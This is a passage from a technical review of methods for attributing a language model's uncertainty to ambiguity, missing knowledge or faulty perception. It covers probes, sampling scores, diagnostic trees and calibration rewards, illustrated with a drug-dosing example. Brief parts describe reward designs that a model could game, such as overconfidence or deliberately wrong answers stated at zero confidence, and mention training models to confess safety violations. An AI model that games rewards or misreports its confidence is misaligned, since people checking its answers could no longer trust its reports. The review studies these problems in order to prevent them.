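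On TriviaQA, the same addition raised the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B from 0.64 to 0.76. But replacing the estimates with the Qwen-generated labels they were trained to predict raised it only to 0.67, so part of the gain probably had another cause. The ambiguity estimates were also weak, with an AUROC of 0.62 on that dataset.

Conversely, a gap in knowledge can hide ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which is ambiguous until the user names the competition. A model that knows of only one champion might give the same name every time. The paper therefore estimates ambiguity from the question's possible interpretations rather than its answers.

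### Checking whether earlier answers sway later ones

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no score based only on the spread of answers can reliably separate ignorance from a question with several right answers. Suppose a model names each of two drugs half the time, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The model may know everything it needs to if both drugs are equally good answers, but it is guessing if only one is right, and the entropy is the same in both cases.

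Yadkori and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, looked for extra evidence by prompting repeatedly. The model answers a question, the software adds that answer to the prompt, and the model answers again. The method assumes that a model that knows the answer is less likely to change it after seeing a wrong one. The score is the mutual information between the earlier and later answers:

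I(A, B) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

Here *a* is the earlier answer and *b* the later one. If the model still names each drug half the time, whichever one is already in the prompt, the score is zero. If it repeats the drug in the prompt 90% of the time, the score is 0.53 bits, which suggests ignorance. In both cases each drug makes up half the answers overall, so semantic entropy would be 1 bit.

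This works only if models respond to earlier answers as the method assumes. A model that knows several right answers may avoid repeating the one in the prompt, which would also raise the score. A model with a firmly held false belief may not be swayed by the prompt, and so would score low. Tomov and colleagues call the assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models handle conflicts between a prompt and what they have learned.

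In tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, the method predicted errors poorly. With Qwen3-14B, the method's prediction rejection ratio was 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.42 and 0.64 for semantic entropy.

### How well probes and sampling detect missing knowledge

In six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, Tomov and colleagues compared sampling methods with probes, which are detectors trained on a model's hidden states. They defined ignorance as the gap between the model's distribution of answers and the correct distribution, which they estimated by counting how often Wikipedia supports each answer. The table shows the fraction of question pairs that each score ranked correctly by ignorance, where 0.5 is chance.

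| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA*) | Several right answers (AmbigQA*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

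Every method did much worse on questions with several right answers, but the definition of ignorance may exaggerate the drop. The correct distribution for a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen* is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that always says Elsa would always be right but would still count as partly ignorant.

Goloburda and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting any valid answer. They wrote 539 matched sets of questions. Each set has one version with a single right answer, one with several right answers and one that is ambiguous. Uncertainty scores still tracked correctness best on the single-answer questions.

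Tomov and colleagues measured disagreement among models from three developers, which are less likely to share the same gaps in knowledge than versions of one model. On TriviaQA, this disagreement performed better than the epistemic scores that other studies obtained from fine-tuned versions of a model or from gradients.

Chat training can weaken sampling methods by making a model's answers more uniform. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.91 for the original Gemma 3 12B to 0.76 for its chat version. It also fell from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B, but rose slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. The neural-network probes scored slightly higher than semantic entropy on the chat versions of Gemma and Qwen, at 0.79 and 0.80.

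Probes also tend to be better calibrated than the confidence a model states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that a probe applied just before the answer was far better calibrated on four sets of factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same advantage in three domains, and its probes were better calibrated after the model had worked out a solution than before.

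The evidence is mixed on whether probes can detect falsehoods that a model repeats consistently. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, but its hidden state indicated doubt. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, well above the score for semantic entropy. However, the probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* failed to detect answers that were consistently wrong. A probe trained on popular misconceptions could learn to recognise that kind of question. This would not help it detect an isolated false belief about a drug.

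Probes succeed partly by detecting which questions are hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states from early in a model's reasoning added little to comparisons across questions once the analysis accounted for question difficulty. They still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

Probes require access to hidden states, so a hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't apply them. Most of these tests therefore used small open models. The results may not predict how well the methods work on the largest models, whose factual errors come more often from failures of recall.

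### Supplying the missing fact

An easier test is to add the missing fact, or a document that contains it, to the prompt and ask again. Kadavath and colleagues asked their model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and P(IK) was 18%. When they added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, P(IK) rose to 78%. Shorter articles generally raised P(IK) more than longer ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

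For the drug chart, the pharmacist could paste in the reference entry on the interaction. If the assistant then lowers its recommendation from 105 milligrams, it probably lacked that information or failed to recall it. Since answers can also change by chance, the pharmacist should compare several runs with the entry and several without it.

A changed answer doesn't prove that missing knowledge caused the original error. An entry that gives the final dose would also correct a misreading or a calculation error, so the added text should state the interaction but not the dose. The change also wouldn't show that the model had never learned the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that article text that didn't contain the answer still helped models produce facts they had failed to recall without it.

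A document can also reduce the model's uncertainty by showing what the question means. An article that mentions only Pac-Man's 256 levels would settle which number the user wants, even if the model already knew both. To check for this, an engineer can first clarify the question without adding facts. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarification reduced uncertainty most in cases labelled as ambiguous and least in those labelled as knowledge gaps.

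The model may also simply follow whatever the prompt asserts. Kadavath and colleagues found that wrong hints somewhat raised their model's P(IK) on mathematics problems. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence from a dialogue between two models that one model's assertion can shift the other's internal representation of what is true. The pharmacist could test for this by supplying a false entry in a trial run. If the assistant accepts it just as readily, the original change is weaker evidence of a gap in its knowledge.

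Even when missing knowledge contributed to an error, it may not have been the only cause. Suppose the entry says to halve the dose, but the assistant has also failed to convert pounds to kilograms. After reading the entry, it would lower its recommendation from 231 to 115.5 milligrams, but the correct dose is 52.5 milligrams.

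## Tracing a likely error to one source

Engineers can trace an error to its source by testing perception and knowledge in a fixed order and seeing where the model first fails. Vo and colleagues developed such a procedure for questions that ask for a fact about something in a picture, such as where a frog lives. To answer, the model must recognise the frog and then recall where it lives.

They tested four open vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings from PopVQA and 2,116 questions about plants and animals from iNaturalist. They had already removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank white image in place of the picture.

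### Four questions and five outcomes

The procedure is a decision tree with four questions.

1. Does the model recognise the subject? The researchers ask whether the picture shows the frog's species, then repeat the question with three wrong names of the same type. The model passes only if it says yes to the right name and no to the others, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16. If it fails on the original picture, the outcome is "unknown entity".
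2. Was the image too degraded? Most of the pictures were clear, so the researchers made poor ones. They took pictures that the model had recognised and added blur, noise, compression and lower resolution in up to four steps. The first version that the model no longer recognises counts as a "visual-evidence failure".
3. Is the answer right? If the model recognises the subject and answers correctly, the outcome is "success".
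4. If the answer is wrong, does naming the subject fix it? "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?", with the picture still present. If the model now answers correctly, the outcome is "unrecallable fact". If it doesn't, the outcome is "unknown fact".

Unknown facts were usually the most common outcome, accounting for 51–64% of the iNaturalist questions and about 37% of the PopVQA questions. Unrecallable facts made up 13–21% of each dataset.

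Some of these labels have better support than others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. They want researchers to rerun the system with only the suspected cause changed. Two of the labels come close to this standard, because degrading the picture made recognition fail and naming the subject made the answer right. But "unknown fact" is assigned by elimination, and the labelling procedure never supplies the fact to see whether the answer improves.

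The tree also assumes that a model always answers wrongly if it doesn't recognise the subject. A model that can't tell one mollusc from another may still say correctly that the animal lives on rocks by the sea, but the procedure would count this as a failure.

### How PR-AUC depends on the base rate

An overseer can't apply these labels to a new question, because assigning some of them requires knowing the right answer. Vo and colleagues therefore trained a probe for each of the four questions. The probes read the model's internal states after it processes the picture and the question but before it starts to answer.

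The probes were evaluated by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a probe ranks ten drug charts by how likely the assistant is to have misread them, and the three misread charts come first, third and sixth. An overseer checks the charts in that order. Recall is the share of misread charts found so far, and precision is the share of checked charts that were misread. Precision is 1/1 when the overseer finds the first misread chart, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third. The average of these, 0.72, is approximately the PR-AUC.

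Now suppose correctly read charts are ten times as common, with ten appearing wherever one did before. The misread charts then rank 1st, 12th and 33rd, and average precision falls to 0.42. The AUROC stays at 0.81 because the probe separates misread from correctly read charts as well as before.

*Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) explains that the PR-AUC of random guessing equals the base rate, the share of cases that the probe is meant to find. The base rate is 0.30 for the first list and 0.04 for the second. A PR-AUC is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

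Researchers disagree about when to use this measure. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend precision-recall plots when the cases of interest are rare, because the ROC curves used to compute AUROC can then make a poor detector look good. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that PR-AUC isn't always better for rare cases and that its dependence on the base rate can bias comparisons between models.

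### What the probes predicted

The table shows the best probe for each question, averaged over the four models, with PR-AUC multiplied by 100.

| What the probe distinguishes | Best probe | Random guessing, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised or unrecognised subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Degraded image or unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer about a recognised subject | 62.7 | 29.6 |
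| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The recognition score of 86.7 is only 12 points above random guessing, while the lower answer score of 62.7 is 33 points above it.

The random scores for degraded images and for facts appear to be swapped. The researchers used equal numbers of degraded images and unknown entities, so random guessing should score about 50 on degraded images, not the reported 31.4. Unrecallable facts made up roughly 30% of the wrong answers about recognised subjects, so the random score for facts is more likely to be 31.4 than the reported 49.8.

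A result from Boyd and colleagues supports this. They show that even the worst possible ranking has a PR-AUC of

1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

where π is the base rate. At a base rate of 50%, the minimum is 0.31, or 31 on the table's scale. One of the probes that Vo and colleagues tried on the question about facts scored 33.2. That would be almost the worst possible result if random guessing scored 49.8, but it is unremarkable if random guessing scored 31.4.

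If the two figures are swapped, the best probe for degraded images beats random guessing by about 47 points instead of 66, and the best probe for facts beats it by about 22 points instead of 4. Vo and colleagues describe the signal for facts as weak, so they may have underrated it.

Different internal states worked best for different questions. The state at the end of the image best indicated recognition and degradation, but scored only 36.0 at predicting whether the answer would be right. States from the last eight tokens of the prompt predicted that best. A detector trained on the finished answers reached 56.2. Semantic entropy scored 29.8, about the same as random guessing, which is surprising because it detected errors fairly well on text-only factual questions.

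### Combining the four probes

The probability of each outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path through the tree. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model recognises the subject, a 30% chance that its answer is then right and, if the answer is wrong, a 70% chance that the fact is unknown. The probability of an unknown fact is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 39%. The probability of a right answer is 24%, and that of an unrecallable fact is 17%. The remaining 20% is divided between a degraded image and an unknown entity.

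An unknown fact is the most likely source of error here, but a report that named only that source would be wrong 61% of the time, even if the probes were perfectly calibrated.

The tree's PR-AUC averaged 49.2 over the five outcomes, compared with 41.2 for a flat classifier that chose among all five at once. Random guessing would average 20, because the five base rates add up to 100%. Vo and colleagues attribute the advantage to the tree's use of image states for some questions and prompt states for others. None of the flat classifiers they tried combined the two, so the gain may come more from the extra information than from the tree structure.

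### Using the prediction to choose a remedy

Vo and colleagues then tested whether the predictions could help correct errors. If the tree predicted success, they kept the original answer. Otherwise, GPT-5 supplied help that depended on the predicted failure, and the original model answered again.

| Predicted failure | Help from GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | Generates a clearer version of the image |
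| Unknown entity | Names the subject of the image and describes it in one or two sentences |
| Unrecallable fact | Rewrites the question to include the name that the original model gives the subject |
| Unknown fact | Gives one to three relevant facts, using the name that the original model gives the subject |

Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points across the eight combinations of model and dataset. On iNaturalist it rose from 5–12% to 40–47%, and on PopVQA from 22–32% to 55–64%.

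Much of this gain probably came from GPT-5's knowledge. A fact relevant to a question is often the answer, and supplying facts accounted for the largest share of the gain in most cases. The clearer images may also have contained new information, since an image generator that recognises a blurred landmark can draw details missing from the blurred picture. The rewritten questions are better evidence for the value of attribution, because GPT-5 added no facts to them.

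To measure what the attribution contributed, the researchers would need to give similar help without using the predictions. They could choose remedies at random in the same proportions, or supply facts for every question. They report no such control in the main text or the appendices.

Suppose a model gets 60 questions wrong because of unknown facts, 20 because of facts it knows but can't recall, and 20 because of unknown entities. If the right remedy corrects half the errors of each kind, perfect attribution would allow 50 of the 100 errors to be corrected. Now suppose GPT-5 instead supplies facts for every question, which corrects half of the first two kinds of error but none of the third. That would correct 40 errors without any attribution, so perfect attribution would add only 10.

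Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe REFLECT, a 2026 method for tracing errors in agents. Its developers did use controls, comparing real repairs with placebo repairs and with repairs at the wrong step. For the picture questions, the equivalent controls would be an irrelevant sentence and the remedy for a different failure.

### Errors that the tree would mislabel

The score of 97.0 for degraded images may not carry over to ordinary photographs. The degraded images all showed subjects that the model had recognised before they were degraded, while the pictures of unknown entities had no added damage. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the damage, without learning whether it caused the failure. If the model failed to identify an unfamiliar plant in a blurred photograph, the probe would probably attribute the failure to the blur, even though a sharper picture would not help.

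Vo and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial damage doesn't represent natural problems such as hidden objects, unusual angles and poor framing. Even with the same kind of damage, the score fell to 84.9 when they trained the probe on PopVQA and tested it on iNaturalist.

They also stress that the labels describe behaviour in particular tests and don't prove what a model has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that models often recalled a stored fact only after reasoning in writing. A model that needs more than the subject's name to recall a fact would fail the fourth test, so the procedure would wrongly label the fact as unknown.

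The tree has no branch for faulty reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how old an actor was when a film came out, and it knows both dates but subtracts them incorrectly. Telling the model who the actor is doesn't correct the answer, so the error gets the label "unknown fact", and GPT-5 might supply dates that the model already knew.

Strong models still make errors of this kind. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) asked models to describe 209 picture puzzles and then solve them. Claude Opus 5 wrongly answered 9% of the puzzles it had described correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly answered 12% of those it had described correctly. Some of these errors may have been perceptual, because the language model that judged the descriptions disagreed with human judges on about 7% of them. Others may involve evidence that the model saw but didn't use, a failure that *Seeing but Not Believing*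 describes as widespread.

Engineers could add a reasoning branch for errors that remain after they supply both a correct transcription and the necessary facts. They would first have to decide what counts as a reasoning error. Jaiswal and colleagues classify the use of a wrong formula as a reasoning error, whereas *MMErroR* (2026), a collection of faulty solutions to questions about images, classifies it as a knowledge error.

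### When an error has two causes

MMErroR is designed so that each faulty solution contains exactly one error, but real mistakes can involve several. For example, two drug charts might both order 1.5 milligrams per kilogram for a 70-kilogram patient.

On chart A, the assistant reads 1.5 as 15. It also doesn't know about the drug interaction, which here requires halving the dose. Chart B involves no second drug, but the decimal point is faint. The assistant reads 15, though it would read 1.5 if it knew that the normal range is 1 to 2 milligrams per kilogram.

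| What the pharmacist supplies | Dose for chart A | Dose for chart B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,050 mg | 1,050 mg |
| A clearer photograph | 105 mg | 105 mg |
| The missing fact | 525 mg | 105 mg |
| Both | 52.5 mg | 105 mg |
| Correct dose | 52.5 mg | 105 mg |

The error has no well-defined single source on either chart. Chart A needs both repairs to give the right dose, while on chart B either one is enough.

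A common test for causes is to make one repair at a time. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for tracing errors in agents, counts a step as a cause if replacing it turns failure into success. With these repairs, the test identifies no cause on chart A and two on chart B.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead divides responsibility into shares using Shapley values, which average how much each repair adds over every possible order of repairs. On chart A, the second repair always gets the credit, because the dose is still wrong after the first. On chart B, the first repair always gets the credit, because it corrects the dose by itself. Each repair comes first in one order and second in the other, so the split is 50% perception and 50% knowledge on both charts. Yet a pharmacist with time for only one check would get the wrong dose on chart A and the right one on chart B.

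In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) propose listing every set of repairs that restores success but contains no smaller set that does. Chart A has one such set, {photograph, fact}, and Chart B has two, {photograph} and {fact}.

Li and colleagues tested this idea on 24 arithmetic tasks in which a small language model played four cooperating agents and one or two messages had been deliberately corrupted. Testing repairs both singly and in pairs identified the right sets in all 24 cases. Testing only single repairs missed every case that needed two, and so did a language model that only read the log. But the researchers had the correct messages ready to substitute, whereas a pharmacist has to find the correct information.

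The method saves computation by testing a pair of steps only when neither depends on the other. On a drug chart, the calculation depends on the reading, so the method would not test that pair. With only three sources, however, engineers can test all seven combinations of repairs.

They would again need several runs of each. Even a careful restart may not reproduce the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. At the higher failure rate, 20 of the 24 continued differently from the original run because the saved states didn't include the position of the random-number generator.

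### What to report when there are several causes

A tree that stops at the first failed test would probably trace the errors on both charts to perception. On chart A, fixing only the photograph would still leave the pharmacist with the wrong dose, twice the correct one. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the tree again after each repair.

The pharmacist doesn't know the correct dose in advance, so the assistant can't report which repairs would succeed, but it can report how each one changes its answer. On chart A, supplying the missing fact after the clearer photograph changes the dose again, from 105 to 52.5 milligrams, while on chart B it leaves the dose unchanged.

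The tree's probabilities can't represent this difference because its failures are mutually exclusive. Assigning 40% to perception and 40% to knowledge leaves no chance that both are at fault. Separate probabilities for each source that needn't add up to the total chance of error would allow for both. But they wouldn't show whether the pharmacist needs both repairs or only one, so the report should also state that.

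A useful report for chart A would be "The decimal point and the interaction both need checking. Correcting only one may still give the wrong dose." For chart B, it would be "The decimal point is unclear. A clearer photograph or the drug's normal range should settle it."

People also disagree about what caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark the steps that caused failures in 289 logs of cooperating agents. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting several possible causes, with the reasoning for each. The experts worked from logs without testing any corrections, so some disagreements might disappear if someone made the proposed corrections and reran the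 task.

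## Getting a model to state the source of its doubt truthfully

Even if engineers can trace the doubt on chart A to the faint decimal point and the unknown interaction, the pharmacist sees only a dose unless something puts that finding into words. The assistant could name the source itself, or separate software, called an external estimator, could measure the doubt and write the warning. Engineers could also train the assistant until its own words match what an estimator measures.

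Asking the assistant why it is unsure takes little effort, but its answer may not match the actual source of its doubt. An external estimator relies on measurement, but it usually needs access to the model's internals and can only identify sources that its designers chose to measure. Training the assistant on the estimator's output removes the need to measure every answer, but the assistant also learns the estimator's mistakes.

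### Asking the model

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* tests 18 models on its benchmark, UA-Bench, which has over 3,500 questions. For each question, a model either answers or reports one of two kinds of uncertainty. "Data uncertain" means the question is ambiguous or lacks information, and "model uncertain" means the question is sound but beyond the model. These labels separate a fault in the input from a limit of the model, but they don't separate perception, inference and knowledge.

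Each label gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash, a model from late 2025, scored 72% for recognising faulty questions but only 29% for recognising its own limits. On mathematics, the version of Qwen3-235B trained to reason was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored 0% for recognising its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8%.

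The scores for faulty questions look better than they are. A model that labeled every question it failed to answer "data uncertain" would score 67% for faulty questions and 0% for its own limits. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 68% and 0%, so it may have used that label nearly every time it failed. But it would get the same scores if it identified about half of the faulty questions and simply gave wrong answers to the sound questions it couldn't answer correctly.

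A manual check found clear cases of both mistakes. One question asked which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's dragon page on a leap day before 2008. Models that lacked the fact often called the question vague or unverifiable. In the opposite case, a problem about two chocolate makers left out a necessary quantity, and models reported that they could not solve it.

Sometimes a model has the relevant information but doesn't report it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguity when asked to judge a question, yet rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) found the same gap with 1,404 pairs of physics videos. In each pair, one change makes the outcome impossible to determine from what the video shows. A model scores well only if it answers when the outcome can be determined and abstains otherwise, and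 the best of 16 vision-language models scored just 0.292. Yet probes on the models' hidden states distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Changing activity along a single direction in one layer made models abstain more or less often, so the models could use the signal.

They were also about four times as likely to notice an impossibility in text as to notice that visual evidence was missing. An assistant that reads photographed charts may therefore give its weakest self-reports where the pharmacist most needs them.

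In other cases, the model has no internal sign of its error to report. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite a 2025 study by Joglekar and colleagues that trained models to confess their errors. The models learned to confess intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to false factual claims. Yona and colleagues conclude that training can't make a model report an error that it doesn't represent internally. Research on models' self-knowledge in general suggests that it exists but is limited. Among the work they cite, Binder and colleagues conclude that models can learn about themselves by introspection, while Ackerman (2026) reports evidence of limited metacognition, which is awareness of one's own uncertainty and the ability to act on it.

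### Letting an estimator write the report

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a system that measures a model's uncertainty before the model explains it. The model receives a claim and two pieces of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. CLUE measures uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for these three verdicts. It then finds the pairs of phrases that matter most to the verdict using the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model links different words. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. The original model then explains its uncertainty using the top three pairs.

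To test whether the explanations were truthful, Sun and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into the input. They recorded how much the entropy changed and whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Truthful explanations should more often mention words that changed the entropy than words that didn't, so the two measures should be positively correlated.

When the researchers simply asked for an explanation, the correlation was negative for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13, meaning the explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. The best version of CLUE, which also steered the model's attention towards the chosen phrases, raised the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.10, but even 0.10 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. The test is also crude, since an explanation can reflect a word's effect without repeating the word.

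Twelve people compared the explanations and preferred CLUE's to those from plain prompting. They ranked CLUE without steering slightly higher overall than CLUE with steering, even though the unsteered explanations scored lower for truthfulness. Readers' approval is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true, and training on approval could favour explanations that only sound right.

CLUE also detects only agreement and conflict in the evidence. If the model's doubt came from a gap in its knowledge, the explanation would still be about the evidence. Software that turned the probes of Vo and colleagues into warnings for the pharmacist would have a similar problem. Their decision tree has no branch for reasoning, so no warning would mention the conversion from pounds.

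### Training the words to match the answers

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to match an estimate based on repeated answers. They used a measure of faithfulness that Yona and colleagues had proposed in 2024. For an answer that makes one claim, it is

faithfulness = 1 − |*D* − *C*|

where *C* is the share of the model's sampled answers that don't contradict the claim, and *D* is how certain the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. If six of ten runs recommend 105 milligrams and the other four 231, *C* is 0.6 for the answer of 105. Stating "the dose is 105 milligrams" without a hedge has a *D* of 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6. Adding "likely", which people take to mean a probability of roughly 55–70%, raises it almost to 1.

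The overall score gives equal weight to each band of *C*, so a model can't do well just by sounding certain about easy questions. A model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5. Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52–0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised their scores only to 0.55–0.59.

The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, added a hedge that matched how much the answers agreed, and fine-tuned the models on the results. Faithfulness rose to between 0.71 and 0.79. They report accuracy on three datasets for only one model, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

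An untrained model's hedge can mislead. For example, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, one model named John Henderson "according to IMDb" and added that it could not be certain. It was answering from memory, so it had not consulted the film database.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, confirmed the problem in 16 models and ten datasets. They also found that methods for aligning confidence with accuracy can make faithfulness worse. The two goals conflict when the assistant reads 15 in every run but such readings are often wrong, because a faithful report would express certainty and a calibrated one would express doubt. Yona and colleagues call confident errors of this kind "honest mistakes" and expect only better knowledge to fix them.

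A hedge such as "likely" also gives no reason for the doubt. Yona and colleagues list explaining the source of doubt as an open problem, and contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". Engineers could extend the training to cover sources of doubt by labelling each answer with the results of the fixed-transcription test. If the doses vary only when the transcription varies, the hedge would mention the handwriting. The labels would need regular updates, because a fixed set of examples can teach a model to express doubt about facts it has since learned.

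### "Certainly Uncertain"

*Certainly Uncertain*, by Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to teach vision-language models about different kinds of uncertainty. Its 178,000 questions about images cover five categories. The paper classes three as epistemic: questions that need outside knowledge, questions too complex for an exact answer, and "extraneous" questions about something missing from the image. It classes the other two as aleatoric: questions about past or future events that the image can't settle, and ambiguous questions. Classing extraneous questions as epistemic is debatable, because training can't recover an object missing from the photograph.

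The researchers built pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. For the extraneous category, software found the object a question asked about, masked it and painted over the gap, so that the question no longer had an answer. For the other categories, GPT-4 read detailed captions and wrote one question of each kind. One of the researchers checked 6,000 extraneous test questions and removed about 1,200 as invalid. Nobody checked the training questions this way, so many of the extraneous ones are probably invalid too.

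GPT-4V got 72% right on a small sample, and the best open model, LLaVA-1.6-34B, got 67% on the full test. Fine-tuning on the new data raised Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy from 64% to 79%. The model's score on a standard set of image questions fell from 73% to 70%, but rose to 77% when the researchers mixed in general training data.

These results don't show that a model can identify the source of its doubt, because the scoring treats every form of "I don't know" alike. Chandu and colleagues leave naming the category to future work. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) criticises the labels as too coarse and sorts uncertainty by whether it comes from the image, the text or the interaction between them. The low scores on TRAPSBench suggest that models in 2026 still had trouble abstaining when visual evidence was missing.

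Chandu and colleagues also proposed confidence-weighted accuracy, which adds the model's confidence to its score if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. They suggest that this could serve as a reward in training, but it would teach overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence scores an average of 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28, while stating 100% scores an average of 0.40.

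### Rewarding honest confidence

A proper scoring rule avoids this problem because its average score is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use it in reinforcement learning with a method called RLCR. Their reward is

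reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

The table compares the two rewards for a dose that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | RLCR reward if right | RLCR reward if wrong | Average RLCR reward | Average confidence-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

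If *p* is the true chance of being right and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the average RLCR reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For any given answer, this is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the reward favors honest confidence reports. Because *p*² grows with *p*, it also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an honest answer with 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. Even with the correctness reward, some proper scoring rules don't work. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

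In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, using its measured accuracy as the target. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes the result as well calibrated, and moderately calibrated on unfamiliar questions. RLCR instead trains the model to answer and to judge its answer at the same time.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B with questions whose supporting passages were sometimes missing. Calibration error was 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with RLCR, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively). On six other datasets with unfamiliar tasks, the error was 0.46 with ordinary training and a still substantial 0.21 with RLCR.

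A separate classifier that judged the ordinary model's answers did almost as well on the familiar questions (error of 0.07). On mathematics, it was better than RLCR at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 versus 0.67). An external estimator can therefore still be the better choice for deciding which answers to check, as long as new cases resemble its training data.

### Why the source needs its own labels

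RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before they state a number, but the reward depends only on the number and the answer. Suppose the assistant is 70% likely to be right and the only problem is a faint decimal point. Its average reward is 0.49 whether it writes "70% sure, because the decimal point is faint" or "70% sure, because I may not know every interaction". Training therefore favours the true explanation only if it helps the model choose a better number.

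The explanations seem to help a little. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip its analysis, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 from ordinary training. But an analysis can improve calibration without identifying the right source of doubt, for example when the model writes only that the question is hard.

Asking a model for several confidence scores doesn't solve the problem if they all depend on the final answer. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains a model to state separate confidences for its reasoning and its answer. The reward penalises a gap between the two when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Compared with RLCR, this reduced calibration error on unfamiliar tasks from 0.20 to 0.16 for one model and from 0.22 to 0.17 for another.

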